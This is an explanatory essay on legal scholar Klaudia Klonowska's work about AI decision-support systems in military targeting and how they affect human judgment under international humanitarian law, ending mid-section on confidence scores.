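# Klaudia Klonowska on human judgment and AI-assisted targeting under international humanitarian law

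## Klonowska's question, the systems she studies and the rules that apply

Klaudia Klonowska is a legal scholar who studies artificial intelligence (AI) used to advise soldiers on whom and what to attack. Her field is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, which governs the conduct of armed conflict and places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Many states say they want to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's output before anyone acts on it. Klonowska asks what AI advice changes if a person still makes the final decision.

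In an Asser Institute interview, *The calls for 'human judgement' in AI warfare are not matched* (2025), she broke the question into smaller ones: which information the systems prioritise, how they frame it, and how that affects what commanders choose. She began her doctorate studying autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them, and later moved to systems that only advise. Diplomats had given these much less attention. On the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Klonowska (2022) complained that international forums dealt exclusively with AI in weapons and that decision aids had no suitable forum.

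### Career and main works

Klonowska did her doctoral research at the Asser Institute in The Hague and the University of Amsterdam, as part of the DILEMA project (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence). The legal scholar Berenice Boutin led the project, which the Dutch Research Council funded for four years from September 2020. According to the Asser Institute's *About the Project*, the team meant to work out why humans must keep control over military technology, then where in military work they must keep a role, and finally how engineers could build legal and ethical limits into the machines. Before her doctorate, Klonowska worked on military robotics at a think tank in The Hague and on surveillance technology exports at Amnesty International. During the doctorate, she spent three months at the US Military Academy at West Point.

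She defended her thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), in Amsterdam on 18 March 2026. She uses "tinkering" to mean the constant modifying and retraining of military AI, which in her view changes legal norms along with the software. The university's record shows an embargo on the full text until 18 March 2028, but the university has released the summary, the table of contents, a list of sixteen interviews and the bibliography. Until the embargo ends, readers who want her reasoning in more detail will have to use her shorter writings.

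In *Article 36* (2022), a chapter in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, Klonowska argued that some advisory systems should undergo the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. She then wrote two posts for the Lieber Institute at West Point, *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), on commanders' judgment, and *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024), on the reported use of AI targeting systems in Gaza. With Tasniem Anwar she published "The Techno-Legal Co-Production of Terrorist Suspects" in 2025. Her Asser Institute profile, *Klaudia Klonowska LL.M*, lists two book chapters from 2026, one with Taylor Kate Woodcock on the limits of comparing humans with AI in legal debates and one with Jonathan Kwik on AI and the future of military law. In March 2026 she co-wrote Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, which applies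 the law of targeting to a real strike.

Klonowska is now a postdoctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris and managing director of a manual on the international law that applies to AI in warfare.

### From sensor data to strike approval

An AI decision-support system is software that filters and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Klonowska distinguishes such software from equipment that only displays information. For example, a video feed shows an analyst what is in front of the camera. Target recognition software interprets that feed and gives the analyst something to act on, so it can affect the decision in a way the feed alone does not.

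The chain starts with satellite images, drone footage, other sensor readings and social media posts, more than any staff could look through. The software sifts this material first. In an example from *Designing for Reasonableness*, a computer vision program processes thousands of photographs and gives analysts only the few in which it detects a "military missile vehicle".

The next stage is drawing up target lists. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe systems that compare a person's habits with those of people already under suspicion and nominate that person as a target if the patterns match. Israel's forces have reportedly used two systems for this stage, the Gospel for objects and Lavender for people. Klonowska quotes Israeli experts who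 place both at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target.

Once a target is on the list, software can help plan the attack. It can propose a munition, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, or lay out several courses of action. During the mission, it can track the target's location. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. A person then approves or refuses the strike. Similar software can help assess the damage afterwards.

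Blanchard and Bruun distinguish systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen and systems that recommend what to do, though a system may do one or more of these. In June 2025 they doubted that AI was yet giving meaningful support at the highest level, where commanders set a campaign's goals. The tools keep changing, though. In March 2026 Just Security cited reports that Claude Code, a tool built on a general-purpose language model, had remained in use during the US operation against Iran.

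The approval comes late in this sequence. By then the software may have determined which images a human would see, which objects in them counted as candidates, and in what order the candidates appeared.

### How advice differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made in general terms beforehand, for example by programming a profile of the things it may attack. It operates only in the phase where the attack takes place, and it need not contain AI; some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system can be used in every phase, but someone has to act on its output before an attack can happen. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes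 the output and acts on it.

In principle, this distinction is clear and gives the human real power to prevent harm. Klonowska accepts it as a concept but doubts that it holds up well in practice. She told the Asser Institute that some tools that people normally operate can switch to an autonomous mode when an enemy jams communications. In her 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, she added that armed forces can easily network software applications or repurpose them. For example, a program written to sort images can end up supplying data to a weapon.

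A decision-support system may need little change to become an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun use the American Patriot air defence system as their example. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. The hardware is the same in both modes, so whether the Patriot counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon depends on a setting and on the orders in force that day.

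### The targeting rules

Klonowska notes in the summary of her thesis that no binding treaty deals explicitly with AI decision-support systems. Their lawful use depends on older rules, mainly those in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have never joined it, but customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains the same core rules. The Just Security analysis applies them to all three states on that basis.

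The first rule is distinction. Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51). Under Article 52, all objects are civilian except military objectives, which must meet two conditions. They must make an effective contribution to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising them must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

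Under Article 50 of the Protocol, anyone who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 similarly requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy is not using houses, schools, places of worship and other normally civilian objects for military action. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Klonowska and her co-author describe a continuum from mere speculation to absolute certainty, and say the acceptable level of certainty depends on the value of the attack, its chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target.

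Article 57 covers precautions and begins with a general duty of constant care to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

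The proportionality rule appears in both Article 51 and Article 57. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison depends on what the attacker expects before the attack, and the Protocol has no formula for it.

None of these articles mentions software or specifies which parts of the analysis a human must do unaided. How far a commander may rely on a machine to meet these duties is therefore debatable, and Blanchard and Bruun list this among the questions that both autonomous weapons and advisory systems raise.

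### The reasonable commander

Words like "feasible" and "excessive" leave room for disagreement, so lawyers consider whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have made the same decision. This reasonable commander standard is not in the Geneva Conventions, but Klonowska explains in *Designing for Reasonableness* that international courts have come to treat it as the threshold for commanders' discretion in weighing proportionality and making other targeting decisions.

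She is quoting a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, written by a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there. The report discusses commanders' "different doctrinal backgrounds and differing degrees of combat experience" as factors in whether a decision was reasonable. Much now depends on this phrase, but the committee was advising a prosecutor and did not decide any case. The Just Security analysis cites the tribunal's trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for the point that military objectives are assessed case by case.

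Lawyers disagree about who this commander is. Klonowska recounts an exchange in which Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen argued that judging an attack requires a solid grounding in military operations. Janina Dill replied that weighing military gain against human life is not a technical matter but draws on basic moral commitments. Both sides were discussing the qualities of a person, and Klonowska thinks the software should be considered as well.

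### One vehicle, three rules

A hypothetical case shows where judgments are made. A drone films a city district. In the footage, a decision-support system labels a vehicle parked beside an apartment block as a missile launcher and puts it at the top of an officer's list. The screen also shows a recommended bomb and an estimate that the strike would kill four residents.

Distinction requires the officer to decide what the vehicle is. The label means that the image resembles images that developers tagged as launchers, and a crane lorry or a drilling rig might resemble them too. Even if the vehicle is a launcher, the officer has to ask whether destroying it now would bring a definite advantage, which it would not if the launcher were a burnt-out wreck. The officer also has to judge the status of the men standing next to it, who may be its crew or may live in the block. If the officer remains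 in doubt, the presumptions of civilian status apply, and someone has to decide how much doubt is too much. The system may supply a confidence score, which indicates how likely its label is to be correct, but no article of the Protocol specifies what score would settle the doubt.

Under the rule on precautions, the officer must find out more if that is feasible. A second pass at a lower angle might reveal what is under the tarpaulin, but it would take several minutes, during which the launcher could fire or drive away. Running a second program on the same footage would be quicker but would verify little. The officer also has a choice of means, such as using a smaller bomb or waiting until the vehicle has moved away from the block. Software can list and even rank these options, but whether the delay is acceptable depends on what the officer knows about the enemy's plans and about friendly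 troops within range.

Proportionality requires the officer to weigh four expected deaths against the value of destroying this launcher today, though the two have no common unit. The officer also needs some idea of how good the estimate of deaths is. The value of destroying the launcher is high if it is about to fire on a town and much lower if the enemy has forty more launchers and no missiles.

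States disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of a building counts as civilian damage when another part has a military use. Suppose the crew stores missiles on the ground floor of the block. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective, so damage to the flats above would no longer count as civilian damage. According to Just Security, the ICRC would still count it. Harm to the residents themselves counts on either view. An on-screen estimate of "collateral damage" therefore depends on a legal position that someone chose when setting up the software.

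Suppose the officer approves the original strike, four people die, and the vehicle turns out to have been a crane lorry. The mistake alone does not make the attack unlawful. A court would ask what a reasonable commander could have decided with the information available at the time. The officer had a label, an estimate and a few frames of video that the software had picked out of thousands. The software did not show the officer an earlier frame in which the crane was lifting roof tiles.

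## How AI advice changes the legal judgments: the doctrinal argument

Klonowska writes in the summary of her thesis that AI advice has "mixed effects" on compliance with the three targeting rules, and that these effects depend heavily on context. The same program might help an officer spare civilians in one strike and contribute to civilian deaths in another.

### Distinction

Her example of harm is misidentification, where statistical errors can lead a force to attack the wrong target and kill more civilians. This danger remains even with a low error rate if real targets are rare. Suppose software scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It detects nearly all the launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of the other vehicles. The officers receive about 1,000 false alerts and 20 correct ones, so about 98% of the alerts are wrong even though the program classifies about 99% of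 the vehicles correctly.

An alert like this gives an officer a reason to look more closely, but very little reason to shoot. On its own, it would leave the kind of doubt that triggers the presumption of civilian status. The program is still useful, because no staff could inspect 100,000 vehicles, but a large one might manage 1,000. Whether civilians end up safer depends on how well people check the alerts.

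### Precautions

Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible, which depends partly on how much time they have. In *Designing for Reasonableness*, her February 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, Klonowska argues that fast processing leaves analysts less time for careful review. A real-time location is useful only until the target moves. Officers can in principle ignore a recommendation, but she thinks a constant stream of them creates a sense of urgency and may prompt hasty decisions.

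This should not excuse a force that sets up software to nominate hundreds of targets a day and then argues that a second look was not feasible because its staff had no time. The force created that time pressure itself and could reduce it by slowing the queue or adding staff, whereas the enemy imposes the deadline when a launcher is about to fire.

Software can also make new precautions feasible. If a program can search a month of drone footage in a minute and find that children play in a courtyard every afternoon, an officer who has it would struggle to justify not running the search.

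### Proportionality

In her more favourable example, Klonowska writes that AI analysis of an attack's indirect effects can expand what counts as reasonable in a proportionality assessment. The English wording could mean that commanders are allowed to do more or that they must consider more. In the Dutch version of the summary, she writes of a broader understanding of proportionality, which fits the second reading better.

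For example, a bomb on an electricity substation might kill nobody, but if the substation powers a water pumping station, people may fall ill weeks later. A planner with a good model of the city's networks could foresee this and would have to weigh it, while a planner without one might miss it in good faith. Better tools would then raise the standard for the armies that own them. But a tool would reveal this harm only if its developers had included the water supply. A program that models only the blast would show zero deaths.

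Armed forces were putting numbers on civilian deaths long before they had machine learning. In its campaign against Islamic State, the United States used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept before a superior had to approve the strike. These thresholds were administrative and did not change what the law allowed. But a commander who knows that the threshold is ten may start to see nine deaths as routine, even though the legal question is whether nine is excessive for this particular target. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine. An AI estimate could anchor a commander's thinking in the same way, and the commander might not know which kinds of harm it includes.

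### Reasonableness beyond the commander's mind

Klonowska does not think it is enough to go through the three rules one by one. They all leave room for judgment, and in *Designing for Reasonableness* she asks where a reasonable judgment comes from.

Lawyers usually assess reasonableness by considering the commander's training, combat experience and values, and treat information as the "factual foundation" that the commander then interprets. A few scholars had already questioned this approach. Asaf Lubin argued that the reasonableness standard fits the intelligence analyst better than the commander. Shiri Krebs showed that aerial images can strongly influence how commanders perceive a target, and therefore what it means for them to be "reasonably certain" that the target is lawful.

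Klonowska next looks at how information reaches the commander. Sensors leave gaps because satellites take pictures only at intervals, drones have to land and recharge, and heavy rain interrupts voice recordings. Algorithms then select from what the sensors captured. One of her examples is software that flags ships straying from standard shipping routes. It would flag a smuggler, but it might also flag a fishing boat avoiding a storm. This selection also influences what seems relevant to the commander.

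She then considers whether a human in the loop can correct for this. It is often difficult or impossible to trace how a neural network reached its output, so analysts who have no other source may be unable to verify a target. A checklist will not help much if they lack the time or means to answer its questions. A commander could therefore act in good faith and still make a bad decision.

From this she concludes that people, tools and procedures produce reasonableness together. Rules of engagement, institutional goals and the time a force allows for review also contribute. So besides choosing and training good commanders, armed forces have to design the software and procedures around them so that reasonable decisions are likely.

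The claim that tools filter what commanders see is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is more open to challenge. A judge sees only the evidence that the rules admit, yet people still assess the judge's reasoning as the judge's own, and a defender of the traditional view could treat commanders the same way. The best argument for Klonowska's wider view is that courts have rules about which evidence to admit, which the parties can contest, while the reasonable commander standard offers no comparable way to assess the software's selection.

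In her most concrete design advice, Klonowska suggests that systems offering several courses of action may encourage people to compare and challenge them, while a system that produces a single answer is more likely to inhibit reasonable decisions. This is plausible, but she cites no experiment for it. If a system has wrongly labelled a crane lorry as a military target, three ways to bomb it all depend on the same error. A list would do more good if it included waiting or not attacking.

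### Whose common sense?

Treating reasonableness as a matter of common sense raises the question of whose common sense should count. In March 2015, two online surveys asked members of the public to judge whether hypothetical attacks with varying numbers of civilian casualties were proportionate. The surveys set off the exchange in which Blank, Corn and Jensen held that judging an attack takes military experience, while Dill appealed to basic moral commitments. In Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality*, the three critics also complained that the surveys did not even mention the legal test, which is whether the casualties are "excessive".

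Dill, who had written one of the surveys, replied two days later in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*. She identified two further criticisms, that her scenarios lacked context and that they asked people to judge the consequences of an attack when the law looks at what the attacker anticipated. In Just Security's *A Reply to Janina Dill*, her critics conceded that civilians' views matter for understanding the consequences of war and its legitimacy, but not that those views should set the legal standard.

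Klonowska does not take a side in the dispute, but she thinks algorithms alter it, because what seems reasonable in a given situation increasingly depends on calculations that the public cannot see and that officers may not be able to follow. Experience helps an officer interpret a picture of the battlefield, but it may not reveal what the software left out of it.

### Can anyone program reasonableness?

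Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, who worked at the same two institutions as Klonowska, tried to express the legal tests as formulas in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023). Although the title refers to an autonomous device, the model also covers advice. A commander could use only the part that assesses proportionality and make the other decisions without the model.

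The system lists the available attacks and removes any that would target protected people or objects. It predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and scores every result on two values, military advantage and the well-being of civilians. Then it calculates an expected score for each value:

expected score of attack d = Σ p(r | s, d) × v(r)

Here r is a possible result, p(r | s, d) is its probability if the force carries out attack d in situation s, and v(r) is its score. The system multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the products. It then compares these totals to apply the legal tests. If two targets offer equal advantage, the system rejects the one that would cause more civilian harm. For proportionality, it uses a coefficient that marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.

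Suppose a strike on a launcher has an expected advantage of 8 and an expected harm of 4, a ratio of two to one. The strike passes if the coefficient, the minimum acceptable ratio, is 1.5 but fails if it is 2.5, and no treaty specifies the coefficient. The advantage score is no more certain, because one proposed way to produce such scores is to train a model to imitate how human annotators score sample results. If the annotators gave the launcher a 5, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the strike would fail under either coefficient.

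Zurek and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling the scoring the main difficulty and perhaps the most controversial element of their approach. They also accept that reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to bomb an enemy leadership meeting in a museum full of art or in a hotel with civilians inside. They suggest that a human commander could do the scoring, but then the system would automate only the arithmetic.

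The paper's proportionality formula also contains a slip. As printed, it passes an attack if the expected military advantage is no greater than the coefficient times the civilian score. The civilian score rises as harm falls, so the formula would reject some attacks for offering too much advantage. The surrounding text makes the intended rule clear, and the formula would be easy to correct, but in a working system an error like this would change which attacks the software presented to an officer as lawful.

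Klonowska lists the model in her bibliography, but in her summary she discusses such attempts in general and concludes that they do not lead to objective or reasonable outputs. Developers make subjective choices when they select data and design a model, and authority shifts towards them. One such choice is who the annotators are. Zurek and colleagues suggest that something like an online public deliberation could supply the scores. The system would learn civilians' moral views if developers recruited the public, and military views if they recruited officers. By choosing whom to recruit, a development team would settle the dispute between Dill and her critics.

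Klonowska's table of contents refers to the "impossibility" of programming objective reasonableness. The model supports her point about objectivity. But it has an advantage over a commander's intuition because its legal tests are explicit. A lawyer could read the coefficient and object to it. The program would also apply the same weights regardless of the hour. This doesn't make the weights correct, but it makes some of them easier to argue about.

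### Comparing humans with machines

In a book chapter summarised in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock criticise the claim, often made by supporters of military AI, that it will follow the law better than people because it is faster and more accurate. They argue that people and AI are wrongly compared as rivals for the same job, when in practice the two work together and the job changes as a result. They also think that common measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations about real wars, and that the supposed superiority of AI helps states justify large investments in it.

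Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the comparison between machines and soldiers. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and security in Copenhagen, was answering Marta Bo, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, but much of what he writes also applies to Klonowska and Woodcock. He argues from consequences that a state may use a machine in a given kind of combat if it can prove that the machine complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do there. Critics complain about biased data and unrealistic tests, and Heller replies that soldiers have biases too and that no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. He asks why anyone would reject a weapon that kills fewer civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on hostilities better than humans.

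Heller applies the same reasoning to advice. Bo had written that decision-support systems can "hamper" their users' autonomy by shaping their choices. Heller says "enable" would be the better word if a system helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately than they could without it. He accepts that people trust machines too much but considers this a problem only when the machine is wrong; when it is right, he thinks the danger is that people will ignore it.

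Heller is right that this is partly an empirical question, and Klonowska's finding of mixed effects supports this. The two positions are also closer than they look, because Heller's test for advice compares soldiers who have the software with soldiers who don't, and so already treats the human and the machine as a team.

There is still disagreement about what to measure. Suppose analysts without software nominate 50 targets a week and get 10% of them wrong, which is five mistakes. With software they nominate 500 a week and get 5% wrong, which is 25 mistakes. The software is an improvement if the measure is the error rate, but not if it is the number of wrongly chosen targets.

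Heller's case is strongest for distinction. He argues that IHL consists largely of binaries, such as combatant and civilian, and that soldiers can usually apply them from visible behaviour. Investigators can often find out later whether a vehicle was a launcher, but they have no comparable way to check whether four deaths were excessive. Klonowska's objection has most force for proportionality, where the idea of an "accurate" recommendation is much less clear.

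### Reviewing advice before its use

Before she wrote about reasonableness, Klonowska proposed one legal safeguard based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. That article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In her 2022 chapter *Article 36*, she argued that decision-support systems significantly affect how states fight and whether they comply with IHL, even if they do not carry out attacks themselves.

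A program that sorts photographs is difficult to treat as a weapon because it does not look like one. On the ICRC's blog, Klonowska addressed this difficulty with the example of cyber operations. Malicious code doesn't look like a weapon either, yet weapons reviews had come to include tools that cause harm indirectly, through a chain of effects. Reviews still excluded cyber espionage because it only collects information passively. The deciding factor was whether a tool used that information to cause active disruption.

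This gives her a way to limit the proposal, which might otherwise extend Article 36 review to every map and spreadsheet in a headquarters. A program that stores footage would not need review, but there would be a good case for reviewing one that picks targets from the footage. Much software falls between the two, and a state that wanted to avoid a review could describe its system as mere data management.

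An Article 36 review would be a good time to ask what the software filters out and whether it offers alternatives. It would be less useful as a guarantee of how the software will perform on the battlefield. In her Lieber Institute post, Klonowska warns that accuracy figures come from controlled tests and may not reflect a system's performance as it changes in the field. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind them as treaty law.

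### Who is answerable?

If people, tools and procedures together produce reasonableness, everyone involved in a bad strike can shift the blame. The commander can blame the tool's label, and the developer can say the commander made the final decision. In the Lieber Institute post, Klonowska mentions responsibility only in passing, as one reason human judgment still matters.

Klonowska's account of how decisions come about does not in itself change who has legal duties. Article 57 still applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack. Zurek and colleagues let the military decide whether to delegate any legal tests to a machine, but hold the commander responsible either way. They expect the commander to know how reliable the system is, roughly how it will behave in the field and how well it would withstand enemy countermeasures. In her thesis, Klonowska also expects more of commanders, who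 should question whether relying on a system is reasonable in the specific situation.

That works well for a commander who ignored warning signs, but less well for the officer who approved the strike on the crane lorry without seeing the frame that would have revealed the mistake. A court would have to decide whether that frame was part of the information available at the time. Klonowska describes the available information as everything the algorithm had access to, and worries that outsiders cannot examine it afterwards. Taken literally, her description would make officers answerable for thousands of images they had no chance to view. But if only the images on the screen count, the more the software leaves out, the easier a strike is to defend. It would be fairer to ask whether the officer should have known that the software discarded such frames, and whether it was feasible to request them.

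The developer who designed the filter is harder to hold responsible, because someone who chose a setting two years earlier did not plan or decide upon this attack in any ordinary sense. Article 91 of the Protocol does make a state that is party to the conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and the state may owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. Article 36 would also require the state to review the filter before anyone used it. But neither article makes the developer personally responsible, although in Klonowska's account developers have gained some of the commander's authority.

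## What military practitioners told her about dashboards, confidence scores and constant modification

Klonowska did not think legal analysis alone could show how AI changes targeting decisions, so for her thesis she also interviewed people who work with it and did field observation. She conducted sixteen interviews, in person or online, between January 2022 and August 2024. Nine of them took place in 2024, the year she spent three months at West Point.

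Klonowska names eight of her 16 interviewees. Commander Michael Brasseur led Task Force 59, an experimental US Navy unit, and Lieutenant Colonel Ton van Heusden was the Dutch envoy to it. Others ran data science for a NATO agency or headed the law department at West Point. Jasper van der Waa, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, had already co-written a paper on confidence measures for decision support. The other eight are anonymous "military practitioners", four Dutch and four American.

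Interviews like these are good evidence of how people build and use a system. If one credible officer describes hiding low scores from operators, that shows the practice exists. But sixteen interviews cannot show how often the software makes mistakes or how many units use it the same way. Klonowska's sample was also not random, because she needed institutions to give her access. Her Asser Institute profile mentions engineers among the people she studied, but the list of interviewees identifies nobody as an employee of a company that sells these systems or as a member of the Israeli or Ukrainian forces. Several interviewees, however, were responsible for bringing AI into their organisations and had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

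Overall, she finds that bringing AI into military work is slow and difficult, contrary to the promise of better and faster decisions. It takes good data, specialised training and an ability to cope with new kinds of uncertainty.

### Why engineers keep modifying the software

The technical part of techno-legal tinkering, Klonowska's term for the constant modification of military AI, starts with training data. A model that recognises vehicles or aircraft learns from images collected earlier, often in another place, but then the weather changes or the enemy finds a new way to hide things. Klonowska's bibliography includes a September 2023 CNN report that Russia was covering aircraft with car tyres, possibly to protect them from Ukrainian drones. A model trained on pictures of bare wings might not recognise a bomber covered in tyres.

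Somebody then has to fix the model, and this is often quickest where the model is failing. According to Klonowska, software engineers already work at the front and adjust systems when their performance fluctuates. Armies have reasons to want this. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends using AI tools in command centres during real operations, partly so that software engineers get feedback. The Australian Army Research Centre links an army's ability to adapt to how quickly it can modify its AI and robots.

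Each fix weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of 10,000 test images, and engineers then retrain it on 500 photographs of tyre-covered aircraft. The new version may recognise these aircraft, but retraining a neural network on new examples can make it worse at old ones, so the 95% figure may no longer hold. Testers would have to repeat the whole test to find out. In a March 2026 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Klonowska said that forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately and that a small change to the code can have big consequences.

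Klonowska's argument about constant modification is stronger for retrained models than for changes to the interface, which she also counts as tinkering. Armed forces have long patched the software in radars and aircraft, and with ordinary code an engineer can often identify the function that a patch affects and test it. But retraining can alter millions of numerical settings at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which images the model will now label differently.

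One proposed safeguard is to forbid systems from continuing to learn on their own after deployment. This would remove one source of change, but engineers could still retrain the model and send out a new version.

In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025), Jonathan Kwik is more hopeful about repeated change. Kwik imagines drones that kill civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from one angle, confuses the model. The testers had considered local clothing but missed that angle. Kwik accepts that the first deaths may be a genuine accident, but objects when other platoons in the region later make the same mistake. To prevent this, Kwik proposes that forces review their systems repeatedly and share what each deployment reveals.

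Kwik and Klonowska agree that no test can anticipate everything, and their views of modification are compatible. An engineer who quietly fixes a model overnight may save lives the next day, but other units still have the old version and reviewers have nothing to examine. If the engineer reports the failure and someone retests the model, the same change becomes a useful precaution. Reporting and retesting take time, which is scarce at the front. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the speed of innovation in Ukraine is part of a trend that already strains US policy on weapons reviews.

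Klonowska argues that the promise of gradual improvement obscures a system's flaws. If next month's version will be better, a commander may put up with this month's errors, and eventually they may seem normal. "I think we have already accepted AI's flaws without realising it", she told the University of Amsterdam. The legal part of her idea is harder to establish. Interviews can show that officers have become used to errors, but not that the law now permits them, because a court could still find it unreasonable to tolerate them. Her claim is best supported when she limits it to what commanders themselves consider reasonable.

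### The engineers who choose the labels

Lawyers have paid little attention to the people who do this work. For the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), Klonowska reviewed what experts had written about Israel's reported use of AI targeting systems and found that they had largely neglected the engineers. One explanation is that the law places its duties on soldiers. She adds that people who describe a system as a "black box" overlook the engineers as well as the machinery. Often nobody expects engineers to record their choices, which makes the system even harder to understand.

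One of her examples is the label "Hamas operative". To train a system such as Lavender to recognise an operative's pattern of life, someone has to decide whose data should carry that label. If the developers included clerks in ministries run by Hamas, the model might treat daily phone calls to those ministries as a sign of membership and flag a plumber or a journalist who makes many such calls. An officer checking the result would see that the person matched the pattern, but not that the pattern came partly from clerks. Klonowska had studied a related process with Tasniem Anwar in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (2025), which deals with the increasingly algorithmic lists that authorities use to classify people as suspects.

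Her other example is the pass mark, where someone decides that 90% accuracy in a test is good enough for soldiers to rely on a system when choosing targets. That decision takes more than technical judgment, because the figure does not show whether the errors are launchers the software missed or buses it mistook for launchers, and the second kind could lead to an attack on the passengers. A lawyer might also accept a higher error rate in a program that tells a drone where to look next than in one that nominates targets.

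Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that IHL does not directly require companies to follow its principles, although their designs affect whether soldiers can comply. The position paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for AI researchers to take part throughout the regulatory process. Its proposals concern autonomous weapons, but the case for consulting people who understand the models applies equally to software that gives advice. More interviews with people inside the companies would strengthen Klonowska's study on this point.

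### Task Force 59 and the single pane of glass

The US Navy used Task Force 59 to speed up its adoption of AI and other data-driven technology in the Middle East, according to the host of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, who was introducing the unit's former chief strategy officer. Its Digital Horizon exercise, which began in November 2022, involved 15 unmanned systems over three weeks, according to a Breaking Defense headline in Klonowska's bibliography. A fleet like this produces far more images and sensor readings than a few people on shore can watch.

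Developers offered a dashboard as the solution. They promote it as a "single pane of glass", one screen that merges many data streams into a common operational picture, the shared view of events that a headquarters works from. The thesis reproduces a sample of one such product, BigBear.ai's Ursa Minor. Klonowska found that the simple screen hides much complexity. The dashboard brings many private companies and their interconnected systems into military work, so examining how one program works may explain little of what an officer sees.

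Suppose a camera on an unmanned boat photographs a small cargo vessel. One program detects the vessel in the picture, another identifies its type, and a third decides whether its behaviour deserves an alert. If the first program misses the vessel, the others cannot assess it. If each program passes on 95% of the vessels that matter, and their errors are unrelated, only about 86% of those vessels will reach the screen. Errors can also build on one another. In her review for the Lieber Institute, Klonowska cites a warning by Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds that a small fault in one algorithm's recommendation can skew the next algorithm's, and so on.

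The officer cannot tell whether an empty stretch of sea on the dashboard means that no ship is there, that no sensor covered the area, or that a program filtered out a ship as unimportant. An officer who knew that no sensor had covered the area could send a drone, but has no reason to if the sea appears empty. Klonowska concludes that dashboards shape how people think as well as what they see, because they determine in advance what merits attention.

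Software may also fill some of the gaps with predictions. In *Deep Sensing, the New Military AI?*, Klonowska and van der Maarel (2025) examined two US Army projects. HADES equips aircraft for surveillance deep in enemy territory, and TITAN is a ground station that merges data from space, the air and the ground. The army calls their work "deep sensing", a name the researchers think plays down the role of AI. The algorithms that filter the sensor data also predict events at places and times the sensors did not cover. If a screen displayed predicted and observed positions in the same way, an officer might mistake a predicted vehicle for one that had been observed.

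Staff officers filtered information for commanders long before dashboards, but a commander could ask them what they had left out and why. A commander using a dashboard can learn this only if the developers kept the discarded material and gave users a way to find it. Task Force 59 was trying out unmanned craft at sea, so its experience is clearer evidence of how a dashboard directs attention than of how it affects a decision to strike.

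US defence intelligence has also had difficulty building a shared picture. Shaun Waterman of Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2025 that it had made three attempts in a decade to create a "common intelligence picture". The first two failed, and officials expected the third to go better.

### What a confidence score measures

Developers can show some of the doubt behind a label by attaching a confidence score to it. Image classifiers often calculate this score with a function called softmax:

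score of label i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

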